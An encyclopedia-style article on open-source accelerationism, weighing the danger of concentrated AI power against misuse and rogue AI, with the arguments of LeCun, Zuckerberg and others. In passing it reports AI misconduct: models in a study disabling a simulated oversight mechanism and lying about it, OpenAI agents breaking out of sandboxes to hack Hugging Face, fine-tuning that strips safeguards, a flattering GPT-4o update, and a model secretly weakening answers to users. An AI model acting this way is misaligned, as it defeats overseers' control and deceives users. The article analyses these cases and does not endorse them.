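# Open-source accelerationism: the view that concentrated power is a greater danger than rogue AI

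## Open weights, closed models and the dangers at issue

Open-source accelerationism is a position in the debate over how to develop artificial intelligence (AI) safely. Its supporters want developers to release powerful AI models for anyone to download, and progress to continue without deliberate delay. They regard control of AI by a few companies or governments as the main danger, and they think fears of "rogue AI", systems that escape human control, are overblown. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the best-known advocates of wide distribution. Opponents object that nobody can take back a model once a developer has published it.

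### What weights are and what people do with them

The models are large neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by passing numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies those numbers by stored numbers called weights. To set the weights, developers start from arbitrary values, run enormous quantities of text or other data through the network, and repeatedly adjust the values to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of what that money buys ends up in the weights, which are a file that anyone can copy.

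Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in a model, nearly all of which are weights). They take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. K3 activates only 104 billion of them at a time, but it still needs a server with many specialised processors. Being free to download the biggest models therefore doesn't mean being able to run them. Smaller models can be much easier to run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that fits on a phone and needs no signal.

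Someone who has the weights can run the model without sending data to its developer, study how it behaves, and share copies. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Bengio and colleagues mention adaptations for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Large firms do this too. Airbnb uses models from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer support, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere did not have to pay to train a model from scratch.

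### Closed, open-weight and open-source

A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or of a company the developer has chosen. Users send it requests through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the developers run the training on their own systems and can refuse customers' data. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The table follows the scale of options that Bengio and colleagues set out, with OLMo added as the last example.

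| What the developer releases | What outsiders can do | Example | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No direct use | Flamingo (Google) | Closed |
| An application | Use the model through that application | Midjourney v7 | Closed |
| An API | Build the model into their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Closed |
| An API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed |
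| Weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer made it | BLOOM (BigScience) | Open-weight |
| Weights, data and code, without limits on use | Also rebuild it, for any purpose | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Open-source |

People often use "open source" for everything in the last three rows, but strictly the term means more than a model anyone can download. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has published one for AI. It requires that everyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.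 Data that the developer cannot legally share may stay private if the developer describes it fully.

Few well-known models meet the definition of open-source AI. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations that manage open-source software, lists Pythia and OLMo as examples that do, and Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral as models that fall short. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires. Kimi K3 falls short because Moonshot has not released its full training data and because its licence restricts use. A company that sells access to language models and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

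The distinction matters for the argument about power. Someone who has only K3's weights can use and modify the model indefinitely, but they cannot rebuild it or check what went into it, and they must wait for Moonshot or another developer with a comparable budget to release a better base model. The weights matter most for the argument about safety, because having them is enough to repurpose a model. So the dispute that participants describe as being about open-source AI is nearly always about open weights.

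### What a developer gives up on release

The developer of a closed model can respond to harm after launch. It can put filters between the model and its users, watch for abuse, ban users who break the rules, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can still do these things on its own service, but it cannot control anyone else's copy.

Filters are the easiest safeguard to remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that whoever runs a model can switch off the filters its developer ships with the weights. Safeguards inside the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, are harder to remove, but further training can undo them too. Casper and colleagues think this is true of any model, given enough data and effort, so developers can only hope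 to make removal burdensome. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards with harmless-looking changes, which standard tests often failed to flag.

Releasing a model's weights also makes its use harder to monitor. The operator of a closed model can see its own traffic and ask customers who they are, but nobody has that view of an open-weight model. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), after a seven-month investigation with the House Select Committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of that use was hard to track. If congressional investigators have that much trouble finding ordinary commercial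 users, a developer is unlikely to find someone who is trying to hide.

Two OpenAI releases show why open-weight models are harder to recall than closed ones. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Had it found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, it could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at over 3 million a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but anyone determined can find a copy saved or posted elsewhere.

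After releasing a model's weights, a developer can forbid misuse in the licence but can no longer prevent it, and enforcement is weak. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used them anyway. An open-weight developer therefore has to do nearly all its prevention before release. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, release the model to small groups first, and test what the model can do after deliberate tampering. OpenAI ran tampering tests on gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

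Closed models are not secure either. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards of current systems at a high rate. They also warn that thieves could take a closed model's weights, which would have much the same effect as a release, perhaps without any of the precautions. As of December 2025 they knew of no publicly confirmed theft. Advocates of open weights see the developer's loss of control as a large part of the benefit of release. A company that cannot cut off criminals also cannot cut off competitors or dissidents, and it cannot raise the price of a copy already on someone else's server.

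Developers have made different choices about releasing their models over time. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first Llama models to researchers who applied. Copies were on the open internet within about a week, and in July Meta made Llama 2 available for general download. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which Bengio and colleagues judge comparable on a number of benchmarks to o1, a leading OpenAI model at the time. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. K3 has nearly two thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2, though parameter count is only a rough guide to ability. Moonshot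 concedes in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that the model trails the strongest closed models, and K3 was far behind them in cyber skills in a British government test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

### Misuse, loss of control and concentration of power

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system that does what they ask. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Fraud and cyberattacks carried out with AI are also misuse, whether the attacker uses an open-weight model or uses prompts to get around a closed model's safeguards.

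Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It can arise from ordinary training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location instead of collecting the coin, and both goals fitted the training data perfectly.

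The worry about rogue AI is that systems with more ability and more access could lead to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues think three things would have to come together: abilities sufficient to defeat oversight, a tendency to use them for that, and a setting that gives the system access and opportunity. Researchers have seen the first two in crude form. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. The researchers were in charge throughout, so this was small-scale misalignment, not loss of control. People disagree about how much they can infer about future systems from such experiments.

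Open-source accelerationists worry most about concentration of power, meaning control over AI, and over what AI makes possible, by so few people that others cannot check them. Bengio and colleagues note that systems which help a government analyse vast streams of data could also enable surveillance and social control. If one government alone had such a system and ran it over the messages and movements of its whole population, a small technical staff could do work that once took thousands of informers and clerks, any of whom might refuse or leak. The AI would be perfectly aligned with its operators and might break no law. A company could hold a milder form of this power if enough hospitals, newspapers and public offices came to depend on a model that only it could alter or withdraw.

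The categories partly overlap. A person might direct an AI system to escape human control, which is both misuse and loss of control. Open weights also do not necessarily prevent dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee regards China's free distribution of models as a strategy to make other countries rely on China.

The comparison is hard because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Developers who keep weights closed and monitor their users can catch more misuse, but they also gain the power to watch and exclude people. If they publish the weights, they give up that power, along with the ability to stop a criminal or withdraw a faulty system. So how a person ranks the dangers largely determines their view of release, even before they consider the facts.

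### What "accelerationism" means

In debates about AI, accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological progress, or at least refuse to slow it down, because its benefits outweigh its harms and delay also does harm, for example when cures arrive too late. Some political theorists had earlier used the word for the idea that the way to get past capitalism is to intensify it, and some violent extremists use it for attempts to hasten the collapse of society. The AI version spread online from 2022 as "effective accelerationism" (often shortened to e/acc), a play on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which many warnings about AI catastrophe had come.

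Open-source accelerationists want both speed and wide distribution, but a person can want one without the other. Someone could want the fastest possible progress and think that a few rich, closed laboratories will deliver it, while someone else could want open weights for scientific scrutiny and be in no hurry.

People who want both open weights and faster AI development disagree about where the technology is heading and how to regulate it. Some see little to fear because they don't expect present methods to produce human-level intelligence, while others expect machines far beyond human ability and welcome them. Some oppose nearly all regulation of AI, and others would regulate how people use it but not its research or release. Many advocates of open weights do not call themselves accelerationists, and some consider the word an insult.

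Commercial interest further complicates the debate. OpenAI and Google, which keep their strongest models closed, signed a July 2026 industry letter against sweeping restrictions on downloadable models, Digital Trends reports. Amazon had not signed it. In December, Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*.

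## The argument and the people who make it

Few advocates of open weights lay out their case step by step, but the claim that wide distribution is safer than closed development rests on five premises:

1. Concentrated control of AI is a grave and likely danger.
2. Open weights reduce that danger.
3. Loss of control is unlikely, or engineers can prevent it.
4. Open weights add little to misuse, because wrongdoers can already get most of what they need elsewhere.
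5. Wide access to capable models helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

The conclusion is that releasing weights is the safer course.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

"Safer" compares two policies, publishing a model's weights and keeping them closed. Publishing is safer if it prevents more harm than it adds:

P × r > M + L

Here P is the expected harm from concentrated power if developers keep their weights closed, and r is the fraction of that harm that publishing the weights prevents. M is the harm that publishing adds through misuse, minus whatever defenders gain. L is the harm it adds through loss of control.

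Under premise 1, P is large, and under premise 2, r is well above zero. The benefit of publishing is P times r, so the argument from concentrated power fails if either premise does. Suppose someone puts the danger of concentrated power at 100 on some scale and thinks that publishing the weights removes a tenth of it, a gain of 10. If publishing also adds 15 through misuse and loss of control, keeping the weights closed is safer, even though concentrated power is the biggest danger.

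Premises 4 and 5 both concern M, and the conclusion needs only one of them. If a release gives attackers almost nothing new, M is small no matter who benefits. If it helps attackers a lot but helps defenders more, M is negative. Someone confident that defenders gain more could favour open weights without worrying about concentrated power.

The conclusion can hold even if loss of control is likely, as long as publishing does not make it much more likely. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control could still favour open weights if they thought closed laboratories would lose control just as easily, or that many competing systems would keep a rogue one in check. Premise 3 is needed for the stronger claim that concentrated power is a greater danger than rogue AI.

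The argument also holds only if no third policy, such as publishing after a delay or giving outside researchers supervised access, does better. The inequality has to hold again for each new model, so a sound decision about one year's models is little help in deciding about stronger ones.

### Whose control they fear

LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which develops AI for the physical world. He made his case in full in a speech at UN Open Source Week in June 2026, which Belshaw transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). LeCun expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants that stay with them all day, for instance in smart glasses. He argues that every assistant is biased, so if a handful of American and Chinese companies supply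 them all, those companies will narrow the languages, values and political opinions that everyone else encounters. Most countries cannot afford to train a leading model. LeCun therefore thinks open platforms, which anyone can adapt, are the only way to keep a variety of assistants, and he compares the need for this variety to the need for a diverse press. He helped start Project Tapestry, a joint effort to train an open model.

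The danger LeCun describes requires only that people rely heavily on AI, with no great advance in the technology. But he also calls the victory of open platforms inevitable, because customers want software that is cheaper and that they can run themselves. His example is the early 2000s, when internet companies abandoned proprietary servers for ordinary hardware and open-source software. If he is right, the market will prevent concentrated control unless governments interfere, which weakens the claim that such control is likely. This may be why regulation bothers him so much. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that LeCun worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to suit themselves, than about human extinction.

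Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, fears instead that only a few people, companies or governments will have superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), he imagines one person with a superintelligent lawyer winning in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about business and cybersecurity, and calls the balance of power the foundation of safety.

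The lawyer example works only if everyone's lawyer is about equally good, which Zuckerberg doesn't assume elsewhere in the essay. When he discusses crime, he reassures readers that the police and the military will have more compute than criminals and so get much more intelligence "from the same models". A rich litigant could likewise buy more compute than a poor one, and Zuckerberg plans to auction additional compute to Meta's customers. People with access to the same model can therefore have very unequal power.

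Open weights are also a smaller part of Zuckerberg's plan than of LeCun's. He mostly promises a service, a personal agent for everyone with a free basic version and a private mode that even Meta cannot see into. Meta could provide all of this without releasing the weights. Users would then have access to superintelligence but no control over it, since Meta could still change or withdraw the model. Zuckerberg's answer is to have Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each release meets them.

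The industry's statement is Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). Its signatories mostly treat concentration as a business problem, in which customers are locked in to one supplier, prices stay high, and a few closed models become "single points of failure". They want American policymakers to widen access to compute, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but they don't commit to releasing anything themselves.

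Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, worries about the effect of concentrated power on science. In his essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he points out that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, and that universities can hardly get access to systems built on their own research. As an example of the resulting power, he cites an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

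The four also disagree about whose power needs limiting. LeCun wants countries other than the United States and China to have AI of their own. Zuckerberg wants individuals to have more power relative to institutions, but he also wants America to stay ahead. He supports the chip export controls that slow foreign laboratories but opposes restrictions on foreign open-weight models. The letter's signatories also argue in terms of American leadership. A policy could satisfy Zuckerberg and the signatories while leaving most of the world as dependent as LeCun fears.

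### How near they think superintelligence is

LeCun and Zuckerberg make incompatible forecasts. In June 2026 LeCun said that AI would take much longer than two or three years to reach human-level intelligence. At an AI summit in India, he said it might come in the lifetime of some of his listeners but possibly not in his own, French Tech Journal reported. He thinks language models are mainly good at storing and retrieving what people already know, except in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether a new result is right. Zuckerberg writes that people will be using superintelligence "in the next few years".

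They therefore have different reasons not to fear rogue AI. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had no worries about recent incidents either, including the one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face on their own. He said the agents did exactly what people had asked, and the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction. According to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system cannot appear suddenly, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

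Some of these reassurances fit closed models better than open ones. LeCun says that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. If well-funded laboratories build bad sandboxes, the thousands of people who download an equally capable model are unlikely to build better ones. Regulators can ground every jet of a faulty type, but nobody can do the same with every copy of an open model. LeCun also said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but Casper and colleagues found that anyone with the weights can undo that training.

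Zuckerberg takes loss of control more seriously. He calls humanity's power over AI the ultimate question, and he proposes to preserve it by having very many agents, serving different people, check one another. He thinks the worst course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. One difficulty he sees is that a self-improving AI system might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so overtake everyone else combined with a fraction of the world's compute. He wants Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies to build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while giving most of their capacity to people's own goals. A few very large companies would therefore be responsible for preventing the outcome he fears most, and people who had downloaded a model could contribute little because they would lack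 the compute.

Because LeCun and Zuckerberg start from such different beliefs, their agreement on open weights is weaker evidence than it looks. If Zuckerberg is right that superintelligence is near, LeCun loses his main reason for calm. If LeCun is right that it isn't, nobody is about to control a superintelligence alone, and Zuckerberg's case shrinks to a more ordinary worry about market power. Evidence of fast progress also raises the expected danger from both monopolists and criminals, since each could do more with more capable AI.

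### Where they stand on misuse

LeCun made the boldest claim about misuse, telling the UN audience that the dangers of cyberattacks and help with biological weapons were "very widely overstated". But he grants that language models can invent things in two fields, and one of them is coding, the skill that matters most for cyberattacks.

Zuckerberg is more careful. He expects wide access to make systems safer over time in cybersecurity, but says there are few precedents in biology. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He proposes tighter controls on physical materials and faster approval of new treatments, and would change course if harmful cases began to appear. Changing course would work better for a model on Meta's servers than for one that people had already downloaded.

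The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and don't claim that these risks are small. They claim that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or be breached. So they rely on premise 5 and don't need premise 4. Whether defenders benefit that much is a factual question, and the letter's main evidence is the record of open-source software.

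Konwinski accepts that AI could enable cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers to civilisation. He thinks these are reasons for more researchers to study the strongest systems, since medicine and aviation became safer because people could find and correct mistakes in the open. In his subtitle he rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a research commons, an institution shared by universities, companies and governments, with enough compute to work at the frontier. The commons is compatible with withholding a particular model's weights, so someone can accept his account of concentrated power and reject the accelerationists' conclusion.

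| Premise | LeCun | Zuckerberg | July 2026 letter | Konwinski |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Concentrated control is a grave danger | Yes: a few companies would filter what people know | Yes: a sole holder of superintelligence would outmatch everyone | Yes, chiefly for customers and competition | Yes: private laboratories decide who may do research |
| 2. Open weights reduce it | Yes, and nothing else will | Yes, alongside cheap access to Meta's agents | Yes | Only in part; researchers also need compute and money |
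| 3. Loss of control is unlikely or preventable | Yes, both | Preventable, if many systems check one another | No position | No position |
| 4. Open weights add little to misuse | Yes | Unsure about biology | Not claimed; the risks are "real and distinct" | Not claimed; misuse could be catastrophic |
| 5. Wide access helps defenders at least as much | Says open platforms are more secure | Yes, over time | Yes, and this is the main argument | Yes, for researchers who find faults |

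LeCun is the only one of the four who asserts premises 3 and 4 without a condition.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta has moved back and forth on open weights. In 2023 its leaders argued every week about whether to publish Llama 2. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun and Andrew Bosworth pressed for release until Zuckerberg agreed. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", partly to keep power out of the hands of a small number of companies, but his position shifted a year later.

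Zuckerberg's position shifted in July 2025 with another letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He still wanted to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible, but he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". After LeCun left the company, French Tech Journal wrote that Meta had "clammed up" and left the open frontier to Chinese laboratories.

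In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg said that Meta would soon resume releasing "some" open-source models because its new AI division was now "up and running". Fortune (2026) reports that Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a personal computer, on the same day. Zuckerberg did not say that the safety concerns of 2025 had gone away, and he now thought superintelligence was closer. Those concerns are consistent with the decision to resume if Meta publishes small models and keeps its strongest ones closed. In that case, though, the essay's argument that superintelligence must reach everyone applies mostly to Meta's service and only a little to its weights.

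### Who profits from which answer

Meta had business reasons for its openness in 2024. Zuckerberg said a "major reason" was his experience of building on Apple's closed platform (Shibu, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*). He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple's phones. Doubters argued that Meta had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to break up a market that others led (The Star, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist*).

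Many of the letter's signatories would also profit from open weights. Nvidia's copy, dated 24 July 2026, lists 25 signatories. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models, and Dell sells the servers. Hugging Face, which Clément Delangue co-founded, hosts the models. Perplexity and Replit build products on AI models and save money when good ones are free, as do the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, two non-profits with a long record in open-source software, also signed. OpenAI and Google are not on this copy, but Digital Trends reported them as signatories, so they presumably joined later. They gave up little by signing, since a company can oppose a ban on open weights and still keep its best models closed.

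The signatories and Zuckerberg both defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. It is most useful to developers who are behind, because it lets them learn cheaply from the leaders. The signatories distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they want to address with targeted legal and commercial remedies rather than broad restrictions on the technique.

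Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and a free model of similar quality would lower the prices they can charge. LeCun says safety warnings serve this commercial interest. In a post of 22 November 2026, which NDTV (2026) reproduces, he accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models and Amodei would stay in control. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, so he was raising such concerns years before Anthropic had anything to sell.

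LeCun also has a financial interest in his views. His company, AMI Labs, is betting that language models won't lead to human-level AI, so his low opinion of them helps it. But he is hard to dismiss as an opportunist, because he argued for open release inside Meta and kept doing so after he left. All of these people could be sincere and still be biased towards what pays them. Their interests are a reason to check their factual claims, but don't show which claims are false.

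### The printing press

LeCun often compares restricting AI to restricting the printing press. In his UN speech he called limits on access "medieval obscurantism", and in his November post he likened Amodei to the Ottoman Empire "banning the printing press for Arabic" to keep control of religious dogma. At VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, he said the Catholic Church had also resisted printing, and he credited the press with mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism.

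Historians dispute the Ottoman history. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, concluded that the story of two sultans banning printing was a rumour that began in early modern Europe. Ottomans took it up in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians made it standard. She and historians who agree with her think the Ottomans had little need of printing because copyists met the demand for books. Kuru (2026), in *The Ottoman Printing Press Debate*, rejects this and blames an alliance between the state and the ulema, the class of Islamic scholars, for a delay of three centuries.

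Some facts are undisputed. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III authorised Ibrahim Müteferrika to print in Arabic script in Istanbul. Christians and Jews had been printing religious texts in the city for 200 years, but Muslims could not print theirs in Arabic script until after 1800, according to Ayers's *Early Muslim Printing*. The sultan's decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing, yet Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* shows that printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking lands began in earnest only in the next century. The slow start fits Schwartz's view that demand was weak, though the remaining limit on religious books could also explain it. LeCun can fairly say that Ottoman rulers decided who could print what, but his claim that they banned the press to protect dogma goes further than the evidence.

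Even if the history were exactly as he tells it, the comparison would be imperfect. Most people who use AI use closed models and learn a great deal from them. Keeping weights closed is therefore more like letting a few licensed printers serve the whole public and decide what to print than like banning reading. That is still a real danger, and LeCun describes it when he talks about assistants filtering information.

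The comparison also depends on what AI models do. LeCun calls language models a natural successor to the press, libraries and search engines because they are a more efficient way to get at information. This is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, but a book can't break into a company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. People now think rulers were wrong to fear the press, because the harm from printed books turned out to be bearable. People disagree about whether the same will be true of powerful open-weight models. The analogy will convince those who already believe that misuse and loss of control are minor, but it gives others no new reason to change their minds.

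## Concentrated power as a danger

Advocates of open weights who warn about concentrated power may mean any of four outcomes. A few companies could dominate the AI market, or they could control what people read and hear. A small group could use AI to capture a state. Ordinary people could slowly lose their influence because businesses and governments no longer need them. The evidence is much better for some of these outcomes than for others, so the premise that concentrated control is a grave and likely danger may be true of only some of them.

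### Market dominance

Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can attempt it. A company that gets ahead attracts more customers, whose payments help finance its next model, and it can use its best model to speed up its own research. Customers build their software around the model, which makes it harder for them to leave. Once enough of them depend on one supplier, it can raise prices, change the terms or turn some customers away, and the rest will have to accept this.

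The market for language models has been concentrated so far, but its leader has changed. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, a combined 88%. It estimated that in 2023 OpenAI had received half and Anthropic only 12%. OpenAI became well known to the general public first and stayed strong there. By its own count, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Businesses can evidently switch suppliers, which limits what a supplier can impose on them, provided they know when it is treating them badly.

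On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model well ahead of its previous one. A paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests and safeguards, disclosed the hidden limit that Konwinski cites, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. When a request seemed to concern the development of frontier models, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage, which gives the design of AI chips and of systems for training large models as examples. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model itself. For restricted requests about cybersecurity and biology, it instead sent users to a weaker model and told them so.

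Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and it said that enforcing the rule this way would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Researchers objected within hours. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so its lead would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that safety warnings are a pretext for monopoly.

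The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. The 11 June version of its *System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that hands such requests to an Opus model instead. The restriction remains, though it is no longer secret, and Anthropic can still use Fable for work that it won't let Fable do for competitors.

This is a clear, if small, case of the danger. A company used its control of a leading model to slow possible competitors, and no government was involved, so nobody can defend the policy as a check on state power. Someone who thinks an AI race is dangerous may defend it as a way to slow less careful participants. But it also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders have no good way to tell which motive mattered more. The secrecy was the worst part, because customers who don't know that an answer has been weakened have no reason to try another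 supplier. Anthropic quickly reversed the policy, but it had disclosed the policy itself and had strong competitors. A company that didn't disclose such policies and had no strong competitors would have been under much less pressure to reverse it.

### Control over what people read and hear

LeCun's argument about AI assistants concerns influence over opinion, which a company could have even if its prices were fair. If people ask an assistant instead of comparing several newspapers or search results, the assistant selects which facts they see and how those facts are presented. Its supplier shapes these choices through the training data, the training itself and the standing instructions it gives the model. A single change affects everyone who uses the assistant. Because the conversations are private, nobody outside the company can read what the assistant told millions of people, which makes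 its bias harder to criticise than a newspaper's. If only a few companies supply assistants, people who distrust one of them have few alternatives.

The argument assumes that talking to an AI system changes people's opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging written messages with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid for eight hours of preparation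 and competed for cash prizes.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems won mostly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were almost unable to tell when a persuader had made things up. People therefore can't be relied on to notice when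 an AI supplier misleads them, whether deliberately or through carelessness.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

When the researchers asked 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, an opinion shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The shift caused by human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments also differ from ordinary use and probably exaggerate the danger, because the researchers told the models to persuade and participants were paid to sit through the conversation. LeCun, however, is worried about an assistant that people consult all day for years, and Hackenburg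 and colleagues think the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Experiments with a single conversation provide little evidence about such repeated use, though even a small lasting effect could matter in a close election if it reached most voters.

Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich companies, campaigns and governments could use the best systems more than anyone else can. Even if everyone had equal access, suppliers could tilt public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. LeCun fears the second possibility, which would remain even if everyone had the free agent Zuckerberg promises. The researchers also mention possible benefits. Cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with rich ones, and people might become better informed if the AI's claims were true.

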